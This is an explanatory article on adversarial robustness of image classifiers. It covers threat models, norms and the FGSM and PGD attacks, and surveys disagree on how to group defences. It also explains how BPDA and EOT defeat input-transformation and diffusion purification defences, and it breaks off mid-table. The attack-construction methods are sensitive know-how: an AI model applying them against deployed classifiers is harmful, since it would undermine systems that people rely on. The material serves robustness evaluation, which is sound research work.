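# Comparing adversarial defences for deep classifiers tested under different attacks

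## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

A deep classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. A small, deliberate change to the input, often one that a person would not notice, can make the network assign a wrong label. Researchers have proposed many defences against this, and they usually summarise a defence by its robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. To interpret this percentage, readers need to know what the attacker could do and which attacks the researchers ran.

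Most of the evidence comes from images, often from three public datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### Classifiers and evasion attacks

An 8-bit colour image stores the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so each value lies between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image is then a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, written x.

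From x the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Suppose a picture of a cat produces logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog". The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the classifier labels the picture "cat".

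A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, in this case −ln 0.665 ≈ 0.41. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an evasion attack keeps the weights fixed and alters the image to raise it. If a slightly altered picture of the cat produces logits of 1.2, 1.5 and 0, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.38, the loss rises to 0.97 and the predicted label becomes "dog", which makes the altered picture an adversarial example.

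According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers were constructing adversarial inputs for simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks. The changes to an input can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an ImageNet classifier's label for a photograph of a panda by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

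### Threat models

An attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and no defence could prevent the "error". A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. NIST also recognises grey-box attackers, who might know the architecture but not the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, based on the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not rest on keeping its design secret. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers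 for each input and keep those from the attacker.

The attacker's capabilities are usually expressed as a budget, ε, on the size of the change to the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when the ℓ∞ change is at most 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. Without those two conditions, the 90% figure is hard to interpret.

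### Norms, and what 8/255 means

The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the change. A norm reduces the thousands of entries in δ to a single number for its size, and researchers use four norms. The table shows all four for two changes to a CIFAR-10 image. One change shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255, and the other switches only ten values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | All values shifted by 8/255 | Ten values switched from 0 to 1 |
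|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one value | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | 1.74 | 3.16 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 10 |
| ℓ0 | the number of values that differ | 3,072 | 10 |

The first change is small in ℓ∞ and very large in ℓ0, and the second is the reverse. For this reason, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, associate ℓ∞ and ℓ2 with dense changes, spread across the input, and ℓ1 and ℓ0 with sparse ones. The table counts altered colour values for ℓ0, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count altered pixels, which would reduce the 3,072 in the table to 1,024.

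An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers also write this budget as "ε = 8", on the 0–255 scale, or as 0.031. It is the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also set an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 there.

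These thresholds are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. This fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn any image plain grey. Real attackers also don't have to stay within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

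### FGSM: one step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest white-box attack for an ℓ∞ budget.

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). For each of the image's values it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, supplies this one as well.
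3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).
5. Clip any value that has left the valid pixel range, a practical step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, includes in its account of the method.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the attack keeps only the sign of the gradient. The model's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, so adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when every entry has size ε and the same sign as its weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score then rises by εmn. For 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, each change is imperceptible and adds only about 0.0003 to the score. Because all the changes push the score in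 the same direction, they add up to 0.96, almost the whole gap between "cat" and "dog" in the example above.

### PGD: many steps

A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide at the far edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for both attacking and training classifiers. The attack begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

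xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the image back within the budget whenever a step has overshot it. For ℓ∞ the projection is simple clipping. Take a colour value that starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. The random start might put it at 105. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next steps take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108.

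The step differs for other norms. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the general rule that each step follows the direction of unit size that raises the loss fastest. In ℓ2, this is the gradient scaled to length one. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

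PGD is a family of attacks, because whoever runs it must choose the number of steps, the step size, the loss and the number of random restarts.

### Attacks of other kinds

FGSM and PGD look for a change within a fixed budget that causes an error, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes one. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack looks for it by minimising a weighted sum of the loss and the size of the change, and searching for the best weighting.

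Black-box attackers have two main methods. In a transfer attack, they build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target, which works because different networks often make the same mistakes. In a query-based attack, they submit many inputs to the target and learn from its outputs. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) distinguish score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the output probabilities, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label.

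### Clean, measured and true robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Defences often lower it. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% when they trained it on adversarial examples. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, recent defences have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, but it remains substantial, especially on harder datasets.

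True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no permitted change can make the classifier get wrong. For N inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ and a classifier C, it is

(1/N) × the number of i for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because its definition covers every permitted change δ, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Exact methods exist, but they do not scale to networks of the size people use.

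So researchers report measured robust accuracy instead, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack suite has done its work. If the suite contains several attacks, an input should count as correct only if all of them fail on it. The measured figure can only overstate the true one, since an attack may miss errors that exist. How far it moves with the attack is plain from Mądry and colleagues' results for one trained network on CIFAR-10, always with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

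| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The classifier is the same in all of these rows. Someone who ran only the transfer attack would have concluded that the defence was nearly perfect. Increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 within the same attack lowers accuracy by another four points.

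### Attack success rate

Papers about attacks tend to report the attack success rate, but they use different denominators. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the classifier originally got right. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all inputs, so an input the classifier already got wrong counts as a success that required no change.

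Suppose classifier A gets 80 of 100 test inputs right before an attack and 40 right after it. Classifier B gets 60 of the same inputs right before the attack and 36 right after it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Success rate, initially correct inputs only | 40/80 = 50% | 24/60 = 40% |
| Success rate, all inputs | 60/100 = 60% | 64/100 = 64% |

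B looks harder to attack by the first count because it has fewer correct answers to lose. A looks harder to attack by the second count.

Accuracy figures can have the same ambiguity. Athalye and colleagues mention a defence whose designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but only over images that the classifier got right without the attack. For a classifier with 78% clean accuracy, that would be about 26% of all images.

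### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. A non-adaptive attack is not tailored to the defence. An attack can be white-box without being adaptive. For example, someone who runs an off-the-shelf PGD program with default settings on a defended network has full access to the weights but uses no knowledge of the defence. If the defence spoils the gradients, PGD will fail even though adversarial examples exist, and a different loss or a substitute gradient might find them. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider testing only with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

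An attack designed for a particular defence can still be weak. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, which ordinary gradients cannot pass through. Its designers adapted PGD to this encoding, trained their network against the adapted attack, and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the same attack, but their own attack reduced the network's accuracy to 30% at the same budget.

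Before that second test, the thermometer encoding paper had reported 80% robust accuracy and Mądry and colleagues had reported 46%, on the same dataset and with the same budget but under different attack suites. As Scionis and colleagues observe, a high figure may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack. The second test showed that thermometer encoding, despite its higher reported figure, was the weaker of the two defences.

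## Where can a defence act, and why group defences that way?

Thermometer encoding changes the numbers that enter the network, while Mądry and colleagues changed how their network learns. A tester has to look for weaknesses in different parts of these two systems, which is one reason surveys sort defences into groups. The surveys disagree about what the groups should be, and some methods fit more than one.

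### Four places to act

A defender can intervene at the input, in the hidden layers, at the output or in the training objective, which is the loss that training lowers. Some systems process an image before the network receives it. The hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, convert the image into successive sets of numbers called features, and the last layer turns the final features into logits.

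JPEG compression is a simple defence at the input. *MAPE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning attacked images, explains that compression removes some of an image's fine detail, and a small adversarial change can disappear with it. In the hidden layers, a defender can insert extra layers of random noise, a defence described in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020). At the output, a defender can add noise to the logits, as surveyed in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018). Adversarial training changes the training objective by generating adversarial examples during training and lowering the loss on them. The finished network has the same layers as an undefended one, but different weights.

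Defences at the input, in the hidden layers and at the output operate every time the classifier labels an image, whereas a defence in the training objective acts only during training. The grouping therefore depends on both where and when a defence acts, and many of the awkward cases arise because a defence can fit one group by where it acts and another by when.

### How surveys sort defences

Akhtar and Mian sort defences into three groups: modified training or input, modified networks, and external models added to a network. They split each of the last two into complete defences, which still try to give the right label, and methods that only detect an attack. JPEG compression and adversarial training share the first group because, in their view, neither deals directly with the network. Even so, they discuss Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training under modified networks. Akhtar, Mian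 and colleagues (2021) moved all adversarial training to the group of model changes in a sequel, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, but conceded that the boundary between adversarial training and other changes to the model is "often abstract".

Machado and colleagues sort defences by objective and by approach. A proactive defence tries to classify attacked images correctly, and a reactive one tries to detect them. The six approaches are gradient masking, auxiliary detection models, statistical methods, preprocessing, ensembles of classifiers and measures of proximity. They define gradient masking by its effect, which is to leave the attacker without useful gradients, and point out that attackers can get round it by approximating the gradients or building a substitute model. But they also put adversarial training in this group, and they call Mądry and colleagues'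 version the most promising defence of its time. Because the group includes both kinds of method, it is a poor guide to testing either.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) is the survey that comes closest to grouping defences by where they act. It divides them into guards, which stand outside the model, and defences by design, which change it. Guards are detectors and input transformations. Defences by design are adversarial training, changes of architecture and certified defences, which come with a proof. The survey counts thermometer encoding as a guard, although the network must be trained on encoded images.

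Other schemes group defences by when they act in the model's life cycle. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, distinguish defences applied before, during and after training. Their examples for evasion attacks are extra training data made by transforming existing images, adversarial training, and cleaning or checking inputs. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) divides the life cycle into five stages according to what the defender controls. The defender controls things such as the objective and the optimisation algorithm during training, but only the input samples at inference, when the finished model makes predictions. The scheme also covers attacks on training data and stored weights, so two of its stages have little to do with evasion.

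*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) groups defences for image classification into five categories: model modification, re-training, pre-processing, defences against patches, and others. The patch category is defined by the type of attack, in which the attacker visibly alters one region of the image. "Others" includes Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model and would fit under pre-processing. It also includes a form of adversarial training against universal perturbations (single changes that work on many images), which would fit under re-training.

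Papers also use "proactive" and "reactive" differently. Machado and colleagues call random resizing of the input proactive, while *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) calls input transformations reactive. Serban and colleagues use "reactive" for a defender who responds to attacks already discovered, and conclude that most of the literature is reactive in that sense.

The table compares three of the surveys on five methods. Deep Contractive Networks, in the third row, are trained with a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in their response when the input changes slightly.

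| Method | Place of action | Akhtar and Mian | Machado and colleagues | Serban and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | input | modified input | preprocessing | input transformation |
| Random resizing and padding | input | modified input | preprocessing | input transformation |
| Deep Contractive Networks | training objective | modified network | preprocessing | architecture |
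| Defensive distillation | training objective, with its effect at the output | modified network | gradient masking | architecture |
| Adversarial training | training objective | modified training, with one version under modified network | gradient masking | adversarial training |

The surveys agree about the two methods that only process the input. They disagree about the three that change training.

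### What the place of a defence tells a user

Someone who has bought a finished classifier may be unable to retrain it, which rules out most changes to the hidden layers and the training objective. Guards place no restrictions on the model, as Serban and colleagues note, whereas defences by design require retraining. The guard itself may still need training. For example, Defense-GAN needs a generative model of clean images, and a detector may need retraining when attackers switch methods.

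A defence that acts on the input can often protect many classifiers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe Defense-GAN as compatible with any classification model, and mention a denoiser that can protect networks other than the one that guided its training. However, *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that preprocessing must suit the type of data, so a method for images will not work unchanged on audio or text.

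It is harder to tell from where a defence acts how much computation it needs. JPEG compression adds little work per image. Feature Squeezing, a detector, makes two simplified copies of every image, runs all three versions through the network and compares the resulting probabilities, which roughly triples the work. Defense-GAN has to search for a suitable replacement for each image. Adversarial training adds no work at inference if the network stays the same size, although Akhtar and colleagues report that it is often thought to require larger networks. Most of the extra computation is in training, and the amount varies greatly. In one comparison they cite, training on CIFAR-10 took 6 minutes with a randomised form of FGSM and 10 hours with PGD, for similar robust accuracy.

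Where two defences act may not reliably predict whether they work together. Akhtar and colleagues say that input transformations combine easily with adversarially trained models, a pairing of defences that act at different points. But Duddu and colleagues tested a rule which predicts that two defences work together if they belong to different stages (before, during or after training) and conflict if they share one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on combinations that work and on combinations that don't, was 40% on eight combinations from earlier research and 36% on thirty new ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

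It failed because defences at different stages can still undo each other. For example, an owner can mark a model by planting a hidden pattern in the training data, and adversarial training can then suppress that pattern. Duddu and colleagues' own method checks whether a later defence removes something an earlier one relies on, or overwrites its changes. It scored 90% and 86% on the same two sets. Their combinations pair protections against different risks, such as evasion and theft of the model, so the figures don't measure how well two evasion defences combine. The results are still a reason to test a combination even when its parts act in different places.

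Knowing where a defence acts helps a tester mainly by suggesting which step of an attack the defence may disturb. An input transformation can stop PGD's gradient from reaching the image. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters images, was therefore tested with two standard techniques for this group. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) replaces the blocked gradient with a usable approximation, and EOT (expectation over transformation) averages gradients over many runs when the transformation is random. A defence at the output is more likely to disrupt the loss the attack uses, so the tester should try a different loss. Adversarial training usually leaves every step working, so the test depends mainly on how thoroughly the attack searches.

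These options closely match the choices in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), which describes a program that assembles attacks. The program chooses an attack algorithm and its settings, a loss function, and a transformation that makes the defended network easier to attack. It can replace a part of the network that blocks gradients with one of three simple functions, including one that returns its input unchanged.

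### Methods that fit more than one group

Defensive distillation shows why we need separate entries for where a defence makes a change and where that change takes effect. The defender trains a network, records the probabilities it assigns to the training images, and uses these as labels to train a second network of the same architecture. No layer changes, so the intervention belongs to the training objective, but its effect appears at the output. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), distillation is meant to cancel the loss gradient from the final softmax layer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a 10³⁰-fold reduction in gradients and a drop in attack success on one network from 95% to below 0.5%.

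Carlini and Wagner's attack bypasses the softmax layer, and Akhtar and Mian report that distillation almost completely fails against it. A tester who knew only that the defence changed the training might run ordinary PGD and find no adversarial examples. For choosing an attack, distillation therefore belongs with the output defences.

Some adversarial training raises the same difficulty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe how a network trained on single-step attacks such as FGSM can learn to distort the loss close to each image, so that the attack produces weak changes. A new single-step attack that begins with a small random step gets past this distortion. The training objective therefore cannot guarantee gradients that are useful for finding strong attacks.

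Randomised smoothing acts in three places. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. The network is usually trained on noisy images as well. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the method changes both training and inference, but list it under training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) lists it under provable defences, as opposed to empirical ones, which offer no guarantee. This label describes the evidence for a defence rather than where it acts.

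Provable defences can act in several places. Serban and colleagues treat them as changes to the model, but PatchCleanser, a later method, acts on the input, where it masks parts of the image and compares the resulting predictions. It works with any image classifier and proves for some images that no patch up to a given size can change the label. It is easiest to record a defence's certificate separately from where the defence acts. In randomised smoothing, the certificate covers the noise, the network and the vote together, so a tester should treat them as one system.

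Feature denoising changes both the hidden layers and the training objective, by adding filtering blocks to the network and training it adversarially. Akhtar and colleagues class the method as a model modification, while *MAPE* lists it among methods that transform the input, although the blocks filter features inside the network.

Knowing that the defence acts in two places suggests how to measure what each part contributes. A tester can train four networks: one with neither change, one with the blocks alone, one with adversarial training alone, and one with both. If measured robust accuracy under the same suitable attacks is 50% with adversarial training alone and 53% with both, the blocks have added three percentage points. Comparing the full defence with an undefended network would also credit the blocks with the gain from adversarial training.

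Detectors all try to identify adversarial images, but they act in different places. Machado and colleagues describe one that examines images with a separate network, one that attaches small networks to the hidden layers, and one that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier's outputs. Feature Squeezing alters the input but makes its decision by comparing outputs. MagNet rejects some suspicious images and repairs others, and surveys classify it differently. Serban and colleagues list it under detectors, Machado and colleagues under proximity measurements, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues under "others".

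Akhtar and Mian's subdivision handles this better because it records separately whether a method only detects attacks and how it changes the system. Detection alone is not always enough. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to know what a road sign says even if someone has tampered with it.

"Ensemble" is ambiguous in a similar way. Some ensembles let several classifiers vote on each image, and so act at the output. Ensemble adversarial training uses several networks to generate adversarial examples, but trains a single classifier on them. Machado and colleagues classify both as ensembles. Grouped by where it acts, ensemble adversarial training belongs under the training objective, and Serban and colleagues also place it there, in their category of adversarial training.

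### Why a group cannot rank its members

A defence's group suggests where to start an attack, but defences in the same group may need different attacks. For example, JPEG compression and random resizing both transform the input, but only random resizing calls for averaging over many runs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that testers must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence and aim them at its weakest parts. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined with improved attacks, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. A tester who applies only the usual attack for a group could likewise miss a stronger one.

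Serban and colleagues rated the strength of defences from one to three stars, and all 19 guards in their catalogue received one star. Adversarial training methods received anything from one to three, so the label alone was a poor guide to a method's strength. The poor record of guards up to 2020 is a good reason to test new ones severely, but it doesn't show that every defence at the input must fail. *DRIFT* reports 60% robust accuracy on one network under PGD with both BPDA and EOT, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The record of other guards cannot settle whether that figure would hold under attacks by other people.

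Even within a group, scores are comparable only if the tests match. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list the best published result for each defence, including three in the model modification group. Among these, ADNet is a detector, and Parseval networks limit how strongly each layer can amplify a change.

| Defence | Attacks covered | Best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | FGSM, JSMA | 95.8% on MNIST |
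| Parseval networks | FGSM | 96.28% on CIFAR-10 |
| ADNet | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner | 93.84% on ImageNet |

JSMA changes a few selected pixels, BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool looks for a small change that moves the input across the boundary between two classes. The three results come from three datasets and three sets of attacks, and the list gives no attack budgets. Ranking the defences by these percentages would put distillation above ADNet, even though distillation's 95.8% was measured without the attack known to defeat it.

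## How do defences that change the input work, and which attacks test them?

Write f for an ordinary classifier and g for a step that processes the image first, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). PGD needs to know how the loss changes when a value in x changes. By the chain rule, that gradient is

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

The second factor is the gradient of the classifier f at the processed image g(x). The first contains J(x), the matrix of derivatives of g, which records how each output of g responds to each input value. An input defence may make the entries of J zero, make them vary randomly between runs, or make them hard to obtain because g is a long computation. Athalye and colleagues call these gradients shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding, respectively. In all three cases f still has the same weaknesses, and an attacker who finds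 a replacement for J can search for them again.

### Rounding

Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, used 3 bits, which leaves eight levels per colour:

g(x) = round(7x) / 7

On the 0–255 scale the levels are about 36 steps apart, at 0, 36, 73, 109 and so on. Every value from 92 to 127 becomes 109, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can move a red value of 100 anywhere from 92 to 108 without changing what the classifier receives.

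A value of 95 also becomes 109, but if the attacker lowers it by 4, to 91, it becomes 73, so rounding enlarges a change of 4 to one of 36. Of the 256 possible values, 112 are close enough to a threshold for an attacker with a budget of 8 to move them across it, so the attacker can still change many of the rounded values.

PGD cannot find these changes because the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. J is therefore zero, which makes the gradient zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. JPEG compression causes the same problem because it splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern.

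### BPDA: replace the derivative

A defence of this kind has to return an image close to its input, or the classifier would fail on clean images too. If g(x) ≈ x, the derivative of g is roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. BPDA puts the identity matrix in place of J:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and skips it in the backward pass. In the earlier example, the defence changes a value of 95 to 109 before it reaches the classifier. If the gradient at 109 shows that a lower value would raise the loss, PGD with steps of 2 moves the 95 to 93 and then to 91. The defence now returns 73, so the next loss and gradient are computed at 73.

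The attacker must keep the real g in the forward pass to avoid wasting effort on changes that rounding erases. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes made their attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

The identity is the simplest substitute for g, but it doesn't fit every defence. Thermometer encoding turns one value into several, so Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. An attacker can also train a network to imitate g and use the network's derivatives. A BPDA step with the identity takes about as much computation as an ordinary PGD step, but each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them.

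### EOT: average over the randomness

Random resizing and padding enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The gradient from one run is correct for the combination used in that run but may be misleading for the others.

EOT aims at the average loss over the defence's random choices, r. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

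∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x, r)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f(g(x, r)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(g(x, rᵢ)), y)

Suppose four draws give gradients of 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.2 for one pixel value. The average is 0.15, so the attack raises the value. An attack that used only one of these draws, picked at random, would have an even chance of lowering it instead. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Each draw needs a forward and a backward pass, so an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes per image.

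The designers of random resizing and padding tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations and measured the 32.8% accuracy mentioned earlier. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't have to try every combination, because it draws a fresh sample at every step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

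### Guo and colleagues' five transformations

Guo and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and three other transformations on ImageNet. In the cropping defence, the network labels 30 random crops and averages its predictions. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the image from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean images.

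In Guo and colleagues' tests, the grey-box attacker knew the network's architecture and weights but did not know about the defence. The attacks changed images by an average of 6% of their ℓ2 norm. Networks trained on transformed images had a clean accuracy of between 65% and 70%. They resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack on 41% of images with cropping, 48% with total variation minimisation and 31% with quilting. With all three combined, they resisted attacks replayed from another, undefended network on about 71% of images. Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, so that even an attacker who knew about it would struggle.

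Athalye and colleagues tested that argument with an attacker who knew the defence but not its random draws. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods against total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest defence had kept over 60% accuracy when images were changed by 1% of their size, the smallest change Guo and colleagues considered. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to 0%, and the classifier gave every image a wrong label that the attacker had chosen in advance.

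This result shows that the original grey-box figures depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. It does not contradict them, because they describe a different attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect in a test on web pages that AI agents read. Accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. The sample was only 60 pages, but the confidence intervals do not overlap.

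### Purification with generative models

Purifiers use a model of what natural images look like. PixelDefend searches within a small distance of the input for the image that is most probable under its generative model. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, with an otherwise undefended classifier. They ruled out an attack on the whole system because gradients would vanish over such a long computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through that computation and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

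Athalye and colleagues also found a weakness in the idea behind Defense-GAN. Some of the images its generator can produce are adversarial examples, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and alters these images, so the researchers used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of MNIST images.

### DiffPure, step by step

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, a purifier built with a diffusion model.

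1. Choose a noise level t* between 0, which means no noise, and 1, which means practically nothing else. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 they chose 0.1.
2. Mix the image with fresh Gaussian noise n: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Remove the noise in small steps. At each step a network estimates which direction makes the noisy image more probable, and the program moves the image that way and adds a little new noise.
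4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1, so the noise in step 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.063, about a fifth of the typical noise. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as the noise increases. They did not prove that the distributions are the same at t* = 0.1, and a much higher t* would erase image content that the classifier needs.

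*DiffAttack* (2023) proposes an attack on such purifiers and lists three obstacles for earlier attacks: vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness and high memory use. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same memory for any number of steps. They handled the randomness by using EOT with 20 draws.

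On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, and 81.40% under BPDA with EOT. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data reached 65.24% under AutoAttack.

### What lowered DiffPure's score

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the program that solves the equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with a surrogate, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Combined with Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack figure, their results separate the effect of the gradients from that of the attack:

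| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

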